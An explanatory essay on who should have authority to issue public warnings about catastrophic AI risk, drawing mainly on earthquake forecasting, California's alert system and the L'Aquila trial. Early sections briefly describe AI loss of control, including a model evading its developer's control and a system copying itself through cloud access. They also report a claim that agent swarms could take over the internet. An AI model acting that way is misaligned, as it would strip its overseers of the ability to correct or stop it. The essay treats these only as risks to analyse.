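# Who should be authorized to issue public warnings about low-probability catastrophic AI risks

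## What is a public risk warning, and what does authority to issue one consist of?

Companies that build artificial intelligence, the organisations that test it (evaluators), governments and individual researchers all warn the public that AI could cause a catastrophe, but nobody has settled whose warning counts. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026. Readers had no agreed way to tell how much weight to give the news.

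Earthquake scientists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. A large earthquake can destroy a city, and the probability of one in a given city in a given week is nearly always tiny, though it varies. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed over 300 people in central Italy, the Italian government asked the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, a group of ten geoscientists from nine countries, what forecasters can know and how officials should use it. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), contains a careful vocabulary for rare disasters, and most of the terms below come from it.

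### Which AI dangers count as catastrophic

"Catastrophic AI risk" here covers large-scale misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people employ an AI system to do enormous harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or to cripple a power grid by cyberattack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, also discuss what they call systemic risks, such as lost jobs and the erosion of human autonomy. Those changes may matter a great deal, but they arrive gradually and call for something other than an urgent public warning, so they fall outside the subject. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for dangers specific to the most capable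 general-purpose models.)

Legislators have tried to put a size on the danger. Under the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most powerful models, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

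- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is not especially high, since the L'Aquila earthquake killed about six times as many people. But it defines how big an AI event has to be before it counts, roughly as a magnitude threshold does for earthquakes.

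Seismologists also distinguish hazard from risk. Hazard is how violently the ground may shake at a given place over a given period. Risk is the damage that shaking would do, so it also depends on how many people live there and how fragile their buildings are. A violent earthquake under an empty desert is a large hazard but a small risk. Likewise, an AI model that can plan a cyberattack is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model, what it can reach and how well its targets can defend themselves. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about loss of control, noting that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability in a model has therefore learned about the hazard but still has to do most of the work of estimating the risk.

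### Forecasts, predictions and warnings

A forecast gives a probability, above zero and below one, that a defined event will happen in a defined place and period. "There is a 1% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 50 kilometres of this city in the next week" is a forecast. A prediction says that the event will or will not happen, without giving a probability. Jordan and colleagues call the first kind of prediction an alarm and the second an anti-alarm. A false alarm is an alarm that is not followed by the event, and a failure to predict is an event that happens without an alarm. Speakers can also issue an anti-alarm unintentionally, if they say something reassuring and the audience takes it as a promise that the event will not happen.

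A forecaster has to specify the event, place and period in advance, because a vague forecast can hardly turn out wrong. Jordan and colleagues give the example of predicting that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy within a year. This will almost certainly come true, but it gives Italians no information beyond the long-run average. In the commission's terms, such a forecast is reliable, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with what then happens, but it has no skill, meaning that it does not improve on a standard reference forecast. "AI will cause serious harm next year" has much the same defect.

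A public risk warning is a statement that a hazard deserves attention or action now, whether or not it gives a probability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one when he said that swarms of AI agents (programs that act on their own) could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). As worded, this was neither a forecast, because "could" gives no probability, nor a prediction, because six months without a takeover would not prove it wrong. Many forecasts are not warnings. For example, an agency that posts a probability of 0.01% every Monday informs people without calling for attention or action.

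The base rate is the long-run probability of an event before anyone takes new information into account, and the probability gain is the factor by which new information raises it. In the commission's illustration, the chance of a large earthquake in some small area and period might be 0.01%, based on long-run rates. A few small tremors that might be foreshocks then raise it to 1%. The probability gain is 100, yet there is still a 99% chance that no large earthquake will happen. Both figures are accurate, but a speaker who mentions only the hundredfold increase will frighten people, and one who mentions only the 99% will reassure them. Earthquake forecasters face this problem constantly because their short-term probabilities vary over orders of magnitude but typically stay below 1% a day.

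### Why yes-or-no alarms break down at low probabilities

One way to turn a forecast into an alarm is to set a probability threshold and raise the alarm whenever the forecast exceeds it. Jordan and colleagues point out that if the probability is always low, at least one kind of error will be common wherever the threshold is set.

Suppose an office monitors 100 dams for 100 weeks, or 10,000 dam-weeks. In 9,900 of these, the instruments detect nothing unusual, and the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing that week. In the other 100, the instruments detect seepage, and the chance is 1 in 100. Suppose the office knows these figures exactly. On average, about two dams will fail, one in a quiet week and one in a week with seepage. The office can choose among three rules.

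| Rule | Alarms | False alarms | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm every week | 10,000 | 9,998 | 2 | 0 |
| Raise it when there is seepage | 100 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise it only when the chance of failure is above 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Even the seepage rule, which looks the most sensible of the three, misses half the failures, and 99 of its 100 alarms are false. The problem comes from forcing a 1% chance into a yes or a no, not from a scientific mistake by the office. If the office had published the probability each week, people downstream would have learned more than they could from any of the three rules. This is why the commission prefers forecasts to predictions for most decisions.

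Better instruments help less than one might expect. *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Matthews, 2025) explains that even a signal that precedes every disaster will produce mostly false alarms unless its false-positive rate, the share of safe periods in which it goes off anyway, is lower than the base rate. If the dam office had a new sensor that caught both failures and went off wrongly in only 1% of safe weeks, the sensor would be 99% accurate but would still produce about 100 false alarms for two true ones. For true alarms to outnumber false ones, it would have to go off wrongly in fewer than 2 safe weeks out of 10,000.

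Matthews thinks it implausible that any earthquake signal could meet that standard, given what scientists know about rock under stress. The commission examined candidates from radon gas to animal behaviour and found none that reliably predicts a large earthquake. Lumley (2015), a biostatistician, roughly estimated that one proposed signal would produce six false alarms a year. Even if researchers improved it tenfold, he noted, a city would evacuate for a false alarm more than once every two years, which he was pretty sure was still too often.

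An alarm that is often wrong can still be useful. Matthews gives the example of breast cancer screening, where about 0.5% of the women have cancer, the test detects 85% of cases, and it wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women screened, about 4 get a correct positive result and about 100 get a false one, so a woman with a positive result has only a 4% chance of having cancer. But the result has raised the odds more than eightfold, and a follow-up test can raise them further. A second test is also a much smaller burden than evacuating a city, and how likely a disaster must be to justify acting depends on the burden of the action relative to the loss it would prevent.

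Anti-alarms, by contrast, are nearly always right. If the dam office's spokesman announced in every week with seepage that the dam would hold, he would be right 99 times in 100, even though the danger in those weeks was a hundred times greater than usual. A long record of accurate reassurance about a rare disaster is therefore very weak evidence that the person giving it knows anything.

Unlike the dam office, real forecasters get their probabilities from models that may be wrong. Jordan and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty and distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty, the element of chance in the events themselves. A forecast of "one per cent, from a model that has passed many tests" should carry more authority than a forecast of "one per cent, but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower", even though the number is the same.

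### Five powers inside "authority to warn"

People usually speak of authority to warn as if a body either had it or did not. It is more useful to split it into five powers:

1. **Access to the evidence:** seeing the instrument readings, test results or incident reports on which a judgement would rest.
2. **Estimating the probability:** turning that evidence into a forecast, or into a judgement that nobody can make one.
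3. **Publishing:** deciding whether the public hears the estimate, when, and in what words.
4. **Advising:** telling people what they should do about it.
5. **Ordering action:** compelling someone to evacuate, rebuild, switch off or stop.

A body may hold only some of these powers. The US Geological Survey monitors earthquakes and estimates their probabilities, and its director has the federal responsibility for issuing warnings of geological disasters, with a council of outside experts to review the evidence first. But the Survey cannot make anyone strengthen a building, because state and local governments set and enforce building codes. In Russia, according to Jordan and colleagues, any person or organisation could send a forecast to the national expert council, but the local commissions that assessed possible signs of an earthquake did not typically release their findings to the public.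 Italy's civil protection department was responsible for protecting people but did not receive all the high-quality data that other agencies' networks collected.

Similar splits exist in AI. A company that develops a model sees the evidence first, makes its own estimate of the risk and decides how much to publish beyond what the law requires. It can halt its own model but not a competitor's. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk they have assessed from models in internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. Citizens cannot obtain these documents through the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. The office therefore has considerable access to information but only a slight duty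 to publish it. Bengio and colleagues are in nearly the reverse position, since they publish at length but make no specific policy recommendations.

Individuals can hold some of the powers too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He had seen evidence that outsiders had not and could post his view on social media without permission, but he could not order anyone to act.

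His case also shows that publishing and advising come in a weak form, in which a person is merely free to speak, and a strong form, in which the state names a body as its source of warnings. That body is an official voice if everyone else remains free to speak, and it has a warning monopoly if the law forbids everyone else to speak on the matter. Official silence does not necessarily prevent public alarm. Jordan and colleagues observe that a lack of official information encourages informal predictions, and before the L'Aquila earthquake a technician with no official backing caused widespread public concern with his.

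There is a good argument for giving some of these powers to separate bodies, because officials who must order an evacuation, and answer for its cost, have a reason to prefer a low estimate of the risk. The commission recommended that an independent panel of experts interpret the forecasts, and that officials decide in advance how they would respond to each level of probability. But passing a warning from one body to another takes time. In March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of California's San Andreas fault, and the state's expert council met by telephone three and a half hours later. It concluded that the chance of a major earthquake might have risen for the next several days and would then fall quickly. The advisory took a full day to reach the state emergency agency's field offices in southern California. The state issued no formal advisory to the public,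 although it had done so in 2001 after a smaller earthquake farther from the fault.

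## How do seismologists publish small probabilities that change from day to day?

Operational earthquake forecasting means updating earthquake probabilities continually and releasing them with official approval. A forecaster typically has to publish a probability that is perhaps a hundred times higher than last week's but still below 1%, and that will probably have fallen again by next week.

### From past earthquakes to a probability

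Forecasters start with the long-run rate. Large earthquakes are too rare to count directly in most places, so seismologists estimate their rate from smaller ones using the Gutenberg–Richter relation, $\log_{10} N = a - bM$, where $N$ is the number of earthquakes above magnitude $M$, $a$ reflects how active the region is, and $b$ is usually close to 1. Each extra unit of magnitude therefore makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, and a region with 10,000 earthquakes above magnitude 2 should have about one above magnitude 6. For a single fault, seismologists can also estimate the average time between large earthquakes by dividing the distance the fault slips in each one by its average slip per year. A fault that slips 4 metres at a time and averages 2 centimetres a year will break about every 200 years.

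Earthquake forecasts change from day to day because earthquakes cluster. One earthquake sets off others, mostly nearby and soon afterwards, and bigger earthquakes set off many more. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake, so a sequence with 100 aftershocks on the first day will have about 10 on the tenth.

The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, puts these regularities into one formula. As in an epidemic, each case can cause further cases, which can cause more. In a common version, the expected rate of earthquakes at time $t$ and place $(x, y)$ is

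$$\lambda(t,x,y)=\mu(x,y)+\sum_{i:\,t_i<t}K\,10^{\alpha(M_i-M_0)}\,(t-t_i+c)^{-p}\,f(x-x_i,\,y-y_i)$$

- $\lambda$ is the number of earthquakes above a minimum magnitude $M_0$ to expect per day and per square kilometre.
- $\mu$ is the background rate, made up of earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.
- The sum runs over every earthquake $i$ so far, with its magnitude $M_i$, time $t_i$ and location $(x_i, y_i)$.
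- $K\,10^{\alpha(M_i-M_0)}$ sets how many aftershocks each one triggers. If $\alpha$ is 1, a magnitude 6 triggers ten times as many as a magnitude 5.
- $(t-t_i+c)^{-p}$ makes the triggering fade. The exponent $p$ is close to 1, and $c$, a small fraction of a day, keeps the rate finite at the moment of the earthquake.
- $f$ spreads the aftershocks over the map, with most of them close to the earthquake that triggered them.

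To get a probability for a given place and week, the forecaster adds up the rate over that area and those seven days, then divides the total by ten for each unit of magnitude between $M_0$ and the magnitude of interest. The result, $N$, is the expected number of earthquakes. The chance of at least one is $1-e^{-N}$, which is nearly equal to $N$ when $N$ is small, so an expected number of 0.002 means a chance of about 0.2%. Since next week's aftershocks will trigger aftershocks of their own, forecasters often simulate the period many thousands of times and count how often an earthquake of the chosen size occurs.

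The formula has no separate term for foreshocks. Any earthquake can trigger a larger one, and people call the first a foreshock only after that happens. In California, about 5% of moderate earthquakes are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres, according to research cited in Goltz's (2026) presentation on the state's warning plans, *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*.

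Jordan (2013) reports in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that, in favourable cases, models of this kind give probabilities 100 to 1,000 times as high as long-term forecasts do. Even then, the daily chance of a large earthquake rarely exceeds 1%.

The gain also depends on the size of the area the forecaster chooses, so someone who wanted a dramatic multiplier could get one by choosing a small area around a cluster of tremors. Jordan and colleagues describe ETAS calculations, made afterwards, for the day before the L'Aquila earthquake. Over about 3,600 square kilometres, an earthquake of that size was 5 to 25 times likelier than the long-run rate implied. Over the roughly 100 square kilometres where the small tremors had clustered, it was about 100 times likelier. The chance for the day was still far below 1%.

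### Two swarms at Bombay Beach

California's experts discussed a small probability of this kind in their March 2009 telephone meeting. More than 50 small earthquakes had struck within a few kilometres of the southern end of the San Andreas fault, near Bombay Beach. The largest, of magnitude 4.8, exceeded any other that instruments had recorded within 10 kilometres of that end of the fault since 1932. That stretch had last ruptured around 1680. Under the long-term model, it had a 24% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in 30 years, or about 3 in 100,000 per day.

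The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, the state's expert panel, estimated that the chance of a large earthquake had risen to between 1% and 5% over the next several days. The long-run chance over three days is about 0.009%, so the council's estimate was roughly 100 to 500 times the long-run chance. No large earthquake followed.

The council used a method that seismologists had developed for this fault. Suppose large earthquakes happen there at a rate $R$, a fraction $q$ of them have a foreshock of the size just observed, and other tremors of that size happen at a rate $B$. The chance that a new tremor is a foreshock is then

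$$\frac{qR}{qR+B}$$

If a fault has one large earthquake a century, one in twenty of those earthquakes has a suitable foreshock, and one or two unrelated tremors occur nearby each century, then the probability that a tremor is a foreshock of a large earthquake is between about 2% and 5%. These inputs are invented but not far from the situation at Bombay Beach. The probability is high because the fault is dangerous and tremors of that size beside it are rare.

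The clustering rules alone give a much smaller number. If 5% of moderate earthquakes lead to a larger one, and magnitude 7 earthquakes are about 160 times rarer than magnitude 4.8 earthquakes, the swarm's largest tremor had about a 0.03% chance of triggering a magnitude 7 within five days. Adding the long-run chance of 0.015% for the same five days would have given a total of about 0.045%, only about three times normal.

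So the size of the warning depended largely on whether being next to a large fault makes a small earthquake more likely to be followed by a larger one. The evidence that it does is weak. In a March 2026 presentation to the council, *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities in California*, Page reported that in the instrumental record earthquakes near major faults are no larger than others, produce no more aftershocks and are no more likely to be foreshocks. The 2009 estimate may well have been too high. The quiet week that followed can't settle this, because a quiet week was by far the most likely outcome under either calculation.

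The delay made the estimate less useful, whichever number was right. If the added risk faded as aftershocks do, with $p$ equal to 1 and $c$ a little over an hour, about a third of the three-day total would have passed before the council met, three and a half hours after the earthquake. About three quarters would have passed before the field offices heard, a day later. Swarms fade less regularly, and Page reports that those in the area last a week on average, with about a 15% chance of ending on any given day. But Goltz told the council that the danger has often declined before it convenes.

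Another swarm began near Bombay Beach in September 2016. The council (CEPEC, 2016) estimated a 0.03% to 1% chance of a magnitude 7 or larger earthquake over the next week. The chance in an average week was 1 in 6,000, according to The New Daily's *California residents on major earthquake alert* (2016), so the swarm raised the estimated chance by a factor of 2 to 60. Page attributes this thirtyfold range to major uncertainties in the forecast, including how long the swarm would last and what mix of small and large earthquakes to expect on that part of the fault.

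The state's emergency agency then issued a public notice that misstated the forecast. According to Beroza's *Background of the September 2016 Salton Sea Earthquake Swarm*, the notice gave the council's percentages but attached them to an earthquake "as large or larger than" the magnitude 4.3 that had already struck, instead of to a magnitude 7. The chance of another earthquake of at least magnitude 4.3 was about 30%. A magnitude 7 is 2.7 units larger and about 500 times rarer, so the notice understated the hazard by that factor. The US Geological Survey published the correct version, and some news outlets used its statement while others used the agency's. The agency corrected its notice three days later, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported the error, but by then nearly all of the added probability had expired.

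The estimate kept changing. A local news report, *Possibility of earthquake on San Andreas Fault after quake swarm at Salton Sea*, gave the Survey's range for the week to 7 October as 0.006% to 0.2%. The lower figure is below the chance in an average week, presumably because it covers only the risk that the swarm triggers an earthquake, not the background risk.

### California's alert levels and what came after

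In 1991 California adopted a protocol for the southern San Andreas with four alert levels, each tied to the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more within three days. The council generally followed it elsewhere in the state, though not consistently. Jordan and colleagues counted how often the state had reached each level by 2011.

| Level | Chance within three days | Times reached, 1991 to 2011 |
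|---|---|---|
| A | Above 25% | Never |
| B | 5% to 25% | Twice: after the Joshua Tree earthquake (1992) and the Parkfield earthquake (2004) |
| C | 1% to 5% | About ten |
| D | 0.1% to 1% | More often, but without formal alerts |

The levels did not determine whether the state issued a public advisory. It issued none for the 2009 swarm, a Level C case, but did issue one in 2016, when only the upper limit of the estimate reached the bottom of Level C. Jordan and colleagues also complained that the council mostly used generic or improvised estimates, and that arranging a meeting each time made its alerts slow and inconsistent.

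California has been slow to update these arrangements. Goltz, who managed the writing of the state's two response plans around 1990, told the council that its Earthquake Advisory Plan was outdated, though he still thought advisories a reasonable approach. Officials have activated that plan many times but have never used its companion, which was for short-term predictions. The companion plan's writers had expected the council to validate more predictions than it did. They divided predictions into "slight" (10% or less), "moderate" (11% to 49%) and "high" (50% or more), whereas the later scale used for the San Andreas puts anything above 25% in its top level.

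At the same meeting, Page said that the council should reconsider its probability levels, according to the minutes in CEPEC's *Public Meeting Notice* (2026). The council set up a subcommittee to work with the emergency agency on a new plan and on templates for advisories. One member argued that Bombay Beach showed how much time an approved template could save. In July 2026, the slides for CEPEC's *Planning Meeting* (2026) still listed the update as work to be done. They also listed a request from the national council for help with a forecast and advisory framework for the Cascadia subduction zone, off the Pacific Northwest.

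The US Geological Survey has automated much of its routine forecasting. Since 2005 it has run a public model of short-term shaking in California, updated hourly on a 10-kilometre grid. By 2026 it was publishing an aftershock forecast after every earthquake of magnitude 4 or more in the continental United States. The first version appears about 20 minutes later, and people can sign up to receive forecasts by text or email. Early versions rely on how aftershock sequences usually behave in that type of region, and later ones also use the aftershocks that have occurred so far.

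Page told the council that seismologists have no reliable definition of an earthquake swarm and no automatic system to detect one or forecast its course. Whether anyone produces a forecast depends partly on staff and on media interest. If the events of 2009 or 2016 happened again, the Survey would automatically issue an aftershock forecast after the larger tremors, but people would still have to improvise estimates for the whole swarm and for the fault beside it.

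Japan's meteorological agency began making probabilistic forecasts of large aftershocks in 1998. New Zealand's scientists issued forecasts after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake in 2016. In March 2026, a member of the Californian council suggested inviting Matt Gerstenberger, a New Zealand seismologist, to explain his country's practice.

### Italy's forecasts and how well they did

Italy has gone furthest towards continuous forecasting. Its National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology runs a system that calculates a new forecast for the coming week every midnight and after every earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system divides the country into 8,993 cells, each a tenth of a degree across, or roughly 8 by 11 kilometres. It leaves out Sardinia, which has too few earthquakes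 to calibrate a model, and the area around Mount Etna, where moving magma causes many of the tremors. For each cell, the system takes a weighted average of forecasts from three models of how earthquakes cluster. Users can ask for the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 4 or 5.5, or of shaking above a chosen intensity.

Italian civil protection officials agreed to the one-week forecast window because it suited their organisation. As of 2023, the forecasts went only to the government's Major Risk Commission because Italian law left the scientists' responsibilities unclear. The commission received reports every four months, and daily during important earthquake sequences.

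Spassiani and colleagues tested 3,407 forecasts that the system had made in real time between 1 January 2013 and 26 May 2020 against 172 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more. A single forecast of a 0.1% chance cannot be right or wrong, so the researchers tested the forecasts as a set. They used the published probabilities to simulate 10,000 earthquake histories, then checked whether the real history was typical of them.

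For most of the period it did. The exception was the sequence in central Italy that began in August 2016 and included a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near Norcia that October. That sequence produced more earthquakes than the forecasts implied. For some hours after a large shock, instruments miss many of the smaller aftershocks, so a model that works from recorded earthquakes underestimates how many more are coming. Leaving out the day after each of the six strongest earthquakes removed much of the discrepancy in the total count. But forecast probabilities agreed well with observed frequencies only when the researchers dropped the whole sequence. The forecasts were thus least reliable during the period's worst emergency, when people would have needed them most.

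The researchers also converted the probabilities into alarms, to test what would happen if officials required a yes or a no. Alarms in every cell whose weekly probability exceeded 0.01% would have covered about 5% of all cells and weeks and caught about 80% of the target earthquakes. Catching 95% would have required lowering the threshold to 0.0028%, which would have put 24% of all cells and weeks under alarm and produced more than 4,000 false alarms for each true one.

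These results are much better than random alarms, but a fixed map of where Italian earthquakes usually happen would also beat random alarms, so the comparison does not show how much the daily updating adds. Most of the 172 target earthquakes were moderate, so the test gives good evidence that the system can follow ordinary seismic activity but much weaker evidence about its forecasts of the rare earthquakes that destroy towns.

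### Testing by someone other than the forecaster

Three of the four people who did that evaluation worked at the institute that runs the system, and the fourth had helped build it. They used standard tests from an outside body, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international partnership that grew out of a five-year comparison of earthquake forecasting models for California begun in 2006.

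Jordan and colleagues explain why seismologists wanted such a body. It may take years of earthquakes to judge a model, and few research groups have the money or patience to wait. Researchers also keep adjusting their models, so the one they defend after five years may not be the one they started with. Published papers rarely contained enough detail for anyone else to repeat the test.

The Collaboratory's rules deal with each of these problems. Before an experiment starts, the organisers fix the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring method. Researchers submit a documented model, preferably as computer code. They may tune it on past earthquakes, but those earthquakes don't count towards the score. They cannot change the model once the experiment begins, and they take no part in the statistical tests. Anyone who reruns the experiment should get the same result.

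Italy joined in August 2009, and researchers submitted more than 30 models. The long-term models gave clearly different forecasts of where in Italy earthquakes were most likely. Testing can eliminate bad models over time, but it works fastest for small, frequent earthquakes. Jordan and colleagues say that fully testing some medium-term models could take decades.

### Do short-term forecasts help anyone?

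A forecast can pass every statistical test and still not help anyone. *The Potential Uses of Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Field, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) names two groups of critics who questioned whether operational forecasts were useful.

Peresan, Kossobokov and Panza argued in 2012 that a method should be used operationally only if rigorous testing shows it can anticipate large earthquakes and the shaking they cause, and that few methods had met this standard. They preferred pattern-recognition methods, which declare alarms over wide areas for months or years. They pointed out that such an alarm can be useful without an evacuation, because many milder measures are available. Jordan and colleagues had been less impressed by pattern recognition, which they said yields gains of only 2 to 4.

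Wang and Rogers argued in 2014 that earthquake preparedness should not rise and fall from one day or week to the next. Strong buildings protect people every day, even when the forecast probability is low, and attention to this week's forecast may draw effort away from constructing them.

Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues answered critics of short-term forecasts in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (2014). According to a summary from the Seismological Society of America, *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting, counter critiques* (2014), the critics had called such forecasts ineffective, distracting and dangerous, and said they would either cause panic or weary people into ignoring them. Jordan and his colleagues replied that critics underestimate the public's ability to recognise an authoritative source and make sensible decisions. Jordan said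 that probabilities can change by a factor of 100 or more, and that people deserve whatever seismology can tell them. He and his colleagues admitted that the uncertainties were hard to communicate but held that "not communicating is hardly an option".

Two of the four authors had a direct stake in the answer, since Marzocchi had helped set up the Italian system and Michael worked for the US Geological Survey. Still, the reply is convincing on the charge that publishing is dangerous. During a swarm, people already know the ground is shaking, and in California in 2009 the council's members faced considerable public interest whether or not the state published anything.

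The objection that short-term forecasts are a distraction is partly about budgets. Jordan and colleagues had themselves called strict building codes and strengthening old buildings the most effective measures a community can take, and in 2013 Jordan warned against letting short-term forecasts undermine that work. Both sides therefore agree that this work matters most, but they disagree about whether a weekly forecast competes with it. Posting a notice on a website costs very little compared with rebuilding a school, so forecasts need not take much money from that work, but neither side offered a measurement.

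So far, the critics have the stronger argument about effectiveness. The commission conceded in 2011 that nobody had convincingly shown what short-term forecasts add to civil protection beyond long-term hazard maps. *The potential uses of operational earthquake forecasting* (Field, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) reports a workshop at which prospective users reached a clear consensus that the forecasts could be useful. That consensus reflects what people expect to do with a forecast, so it isn't evidence that anyone has come to less harm by acting on a 1% probability.

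## What happens to forecasters whose warnings or reassurances prove wrong?

Before the earthquake in the spring of 2009, the people of L'Aquila had an amateur's predictions and an official's reassurance, but no published earthquake probability to act on. An Italian court later convicted seven people of manslaughter over the reassurance. Commentators around the world wrongly described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Higher courts cleared six of the seven, for reasons that also did not concern a failure to predict it.

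### The swarm and the reassurance

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in December 2008. Crispi's Italian legal analysis of the case, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Schools closed and reopened as the tremors came and went.

From February the news media also carried the predictions of Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the Gran Sasso physics laboratory near the city. Giuliani measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, with detectors he had designed himself. Some people left their towns because of his predictions. According to *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, at least two of them were false alarms, and nobody has produced hard evidence that he gave the public or any authority a valid prediction of the main earthquake. Government scientists correctly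 replied that no validated method of prediction existed, that swarms were common in the area and that the chance of a larger earthquake remained small, but people kept worrying.

On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 earthquake shook L'Aquila. That same day, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no further tremors, a reassurance no seismologist could have supported. The national Civil Protection Department then called experts from the Major Risk Commission, its scientific advisory body, to meet in the city the next day.

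In a wiretapped call, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation", meant to reassure the public. He said the experts would tell people that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because the tremors released energy and so the damaging earthquake would never come.

The theory that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy is wrong. Each unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases roughly 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4. A hundred magnitude 4 tremors would release less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that followed. Because earthquakes cluster, a swarm also makes a large one more likely.

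The experts did not endorse the theory in their written conclusions. *New challenges for seismology and decision makers after L'Aquila trial* (Marzocchi, 2013) summarises the minutes as three findings: nobody can predict earthquakes deterministically, the L'Aquila region has the highest seismic hazard in Italy, and a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term.

But the public heard mainly from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who was not a seismologist. In a television interview, he said that the scientific community saw no danger because energy was being discharged continually, and that the situation looked favourable. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded the interview a few hours before the meeting and that the station broadcast it afterwards. At the press conference after the meeting,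 he did not correct himself, and added that, for the moment, nobody expected a stronger tremor than those already felt.

Families in L'Aquila had a custom of going outdoors after a strong tremor, in case a worse one followed. On the night of 5 April, tremors of about magnitude 4 struck at 22:48 and again at 00:39. Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside. He remembered hearing that each shock made a big earthquake less likely, and he persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed their building, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people. The earthquake killed 309 people in all.

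De Bernardinis's reassurance, like most reassurances about rare disasters, was likely to prove correct. If it had, nobody would have had much reason to notice that the explanation behind it was false.

### What the prosecutors charged

In June 2010, prosecutors indicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers. Scientific societies protested that the prosecutors were punishing people for not doing the impossible, and a petition to Italy's president gathered about 4,000 signatures.

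The indictment charged the seven defendants with negligent homicide and negligent injury. It alleged that they had assessed the risk in a way that was "generic and ineffective" and had given the authorities and the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information about the seismic swarm. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* likewise reports that the trial documents concern how the defendants communicated risk. Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the trial one of the most misunderstood recent events in disaster risk reduction.

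So the prosecution had to show that the seven had carelessly reassured people, that this had led particular residents to stay indoors, and that those residents had died as a result. It named 29 people who, it said, would otherwise have gone outside. It did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the earthquake of 6 April.

### Why six were cleared and one was not

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He explained the verdict in 943 pages. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he thought their guilt "particularly high" because they had consciously and uncritically taken part in Bertolaso's media operation.

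Billi accepted that nobody can predict the date, place or size of an earthquake, but he held that the defendants could foresee the *risk* of one and that a 1992 civil protection law obliged them to analyse that risk properly. He judged their analysis superficial. He also treated the seven as a single body with shared knowledge, so he held each responsible for what the others had said.

Legal scholars objected to most of this. The 1992 law describes the tasks of civil protection but does not say how an expert should analyze risk, so scientists could not have learned from it what to do differently. Billi appointed no independent experts to establish what a competent seismologist could have concluded on 31 March. Without their evidence, it is hard to see how he could tell a superficial analysis from an accurate statement that little is known.

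The appeal court in L'Aquila acquitted the six scientists and engineers on 10 November 2014. It found that the meeting had not been an official session of the commission, so it examined what each person had said. It found no evidence that the knowledge of the time allowed a different assessment, and nothing reassuring in the experts' statements about short-term prediction. It also found that the duty to inform the public belonged to the Civil Protection Department, not the experts. The invitation to the meeting had not mentioned communication, and the experts believed they were advising officials.

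One of the six had spoken on television after the meeting, but he had said only that nobody can predict earthquakes, and no witness mentioned his words as a reason for staying at home.

De Bernardinis's position differed on every point. His department was responsible for telling people about the risk. He was not an expert, and he gave a scientific opinion before hearing from the experts. The opinion was false, and he didn't correct it. The court convicted him of negligence but cut his sentence to two years, suspended.

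Italy's supreme court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the acquittals and the conviction on 20 November 2015 and published its written reasons the following March. *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (Cavallo, 2016), a commentary that strongly favours the acquittals, quotes the passages that matter most for later cases. The court held that scientific inquiry must be completely free, and that a scientist's social responsibility begins when the work becomes public. It also held that civil protection bodies must give the public transparent, scientifically correct information in clear and unequivocal language.

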